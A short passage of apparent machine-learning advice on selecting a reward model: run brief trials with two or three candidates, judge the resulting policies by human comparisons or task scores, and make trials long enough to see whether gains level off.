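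After this screening, short trial runs with two or three candidates would probably be more informative than another benchmark. The developer needs to judge the resulting policies by something other than the reward models, such as human comparisons or task scores. An early lead can disappear, so the trial should be about as long as the planned training or include a check on whether the gains are levelling off.
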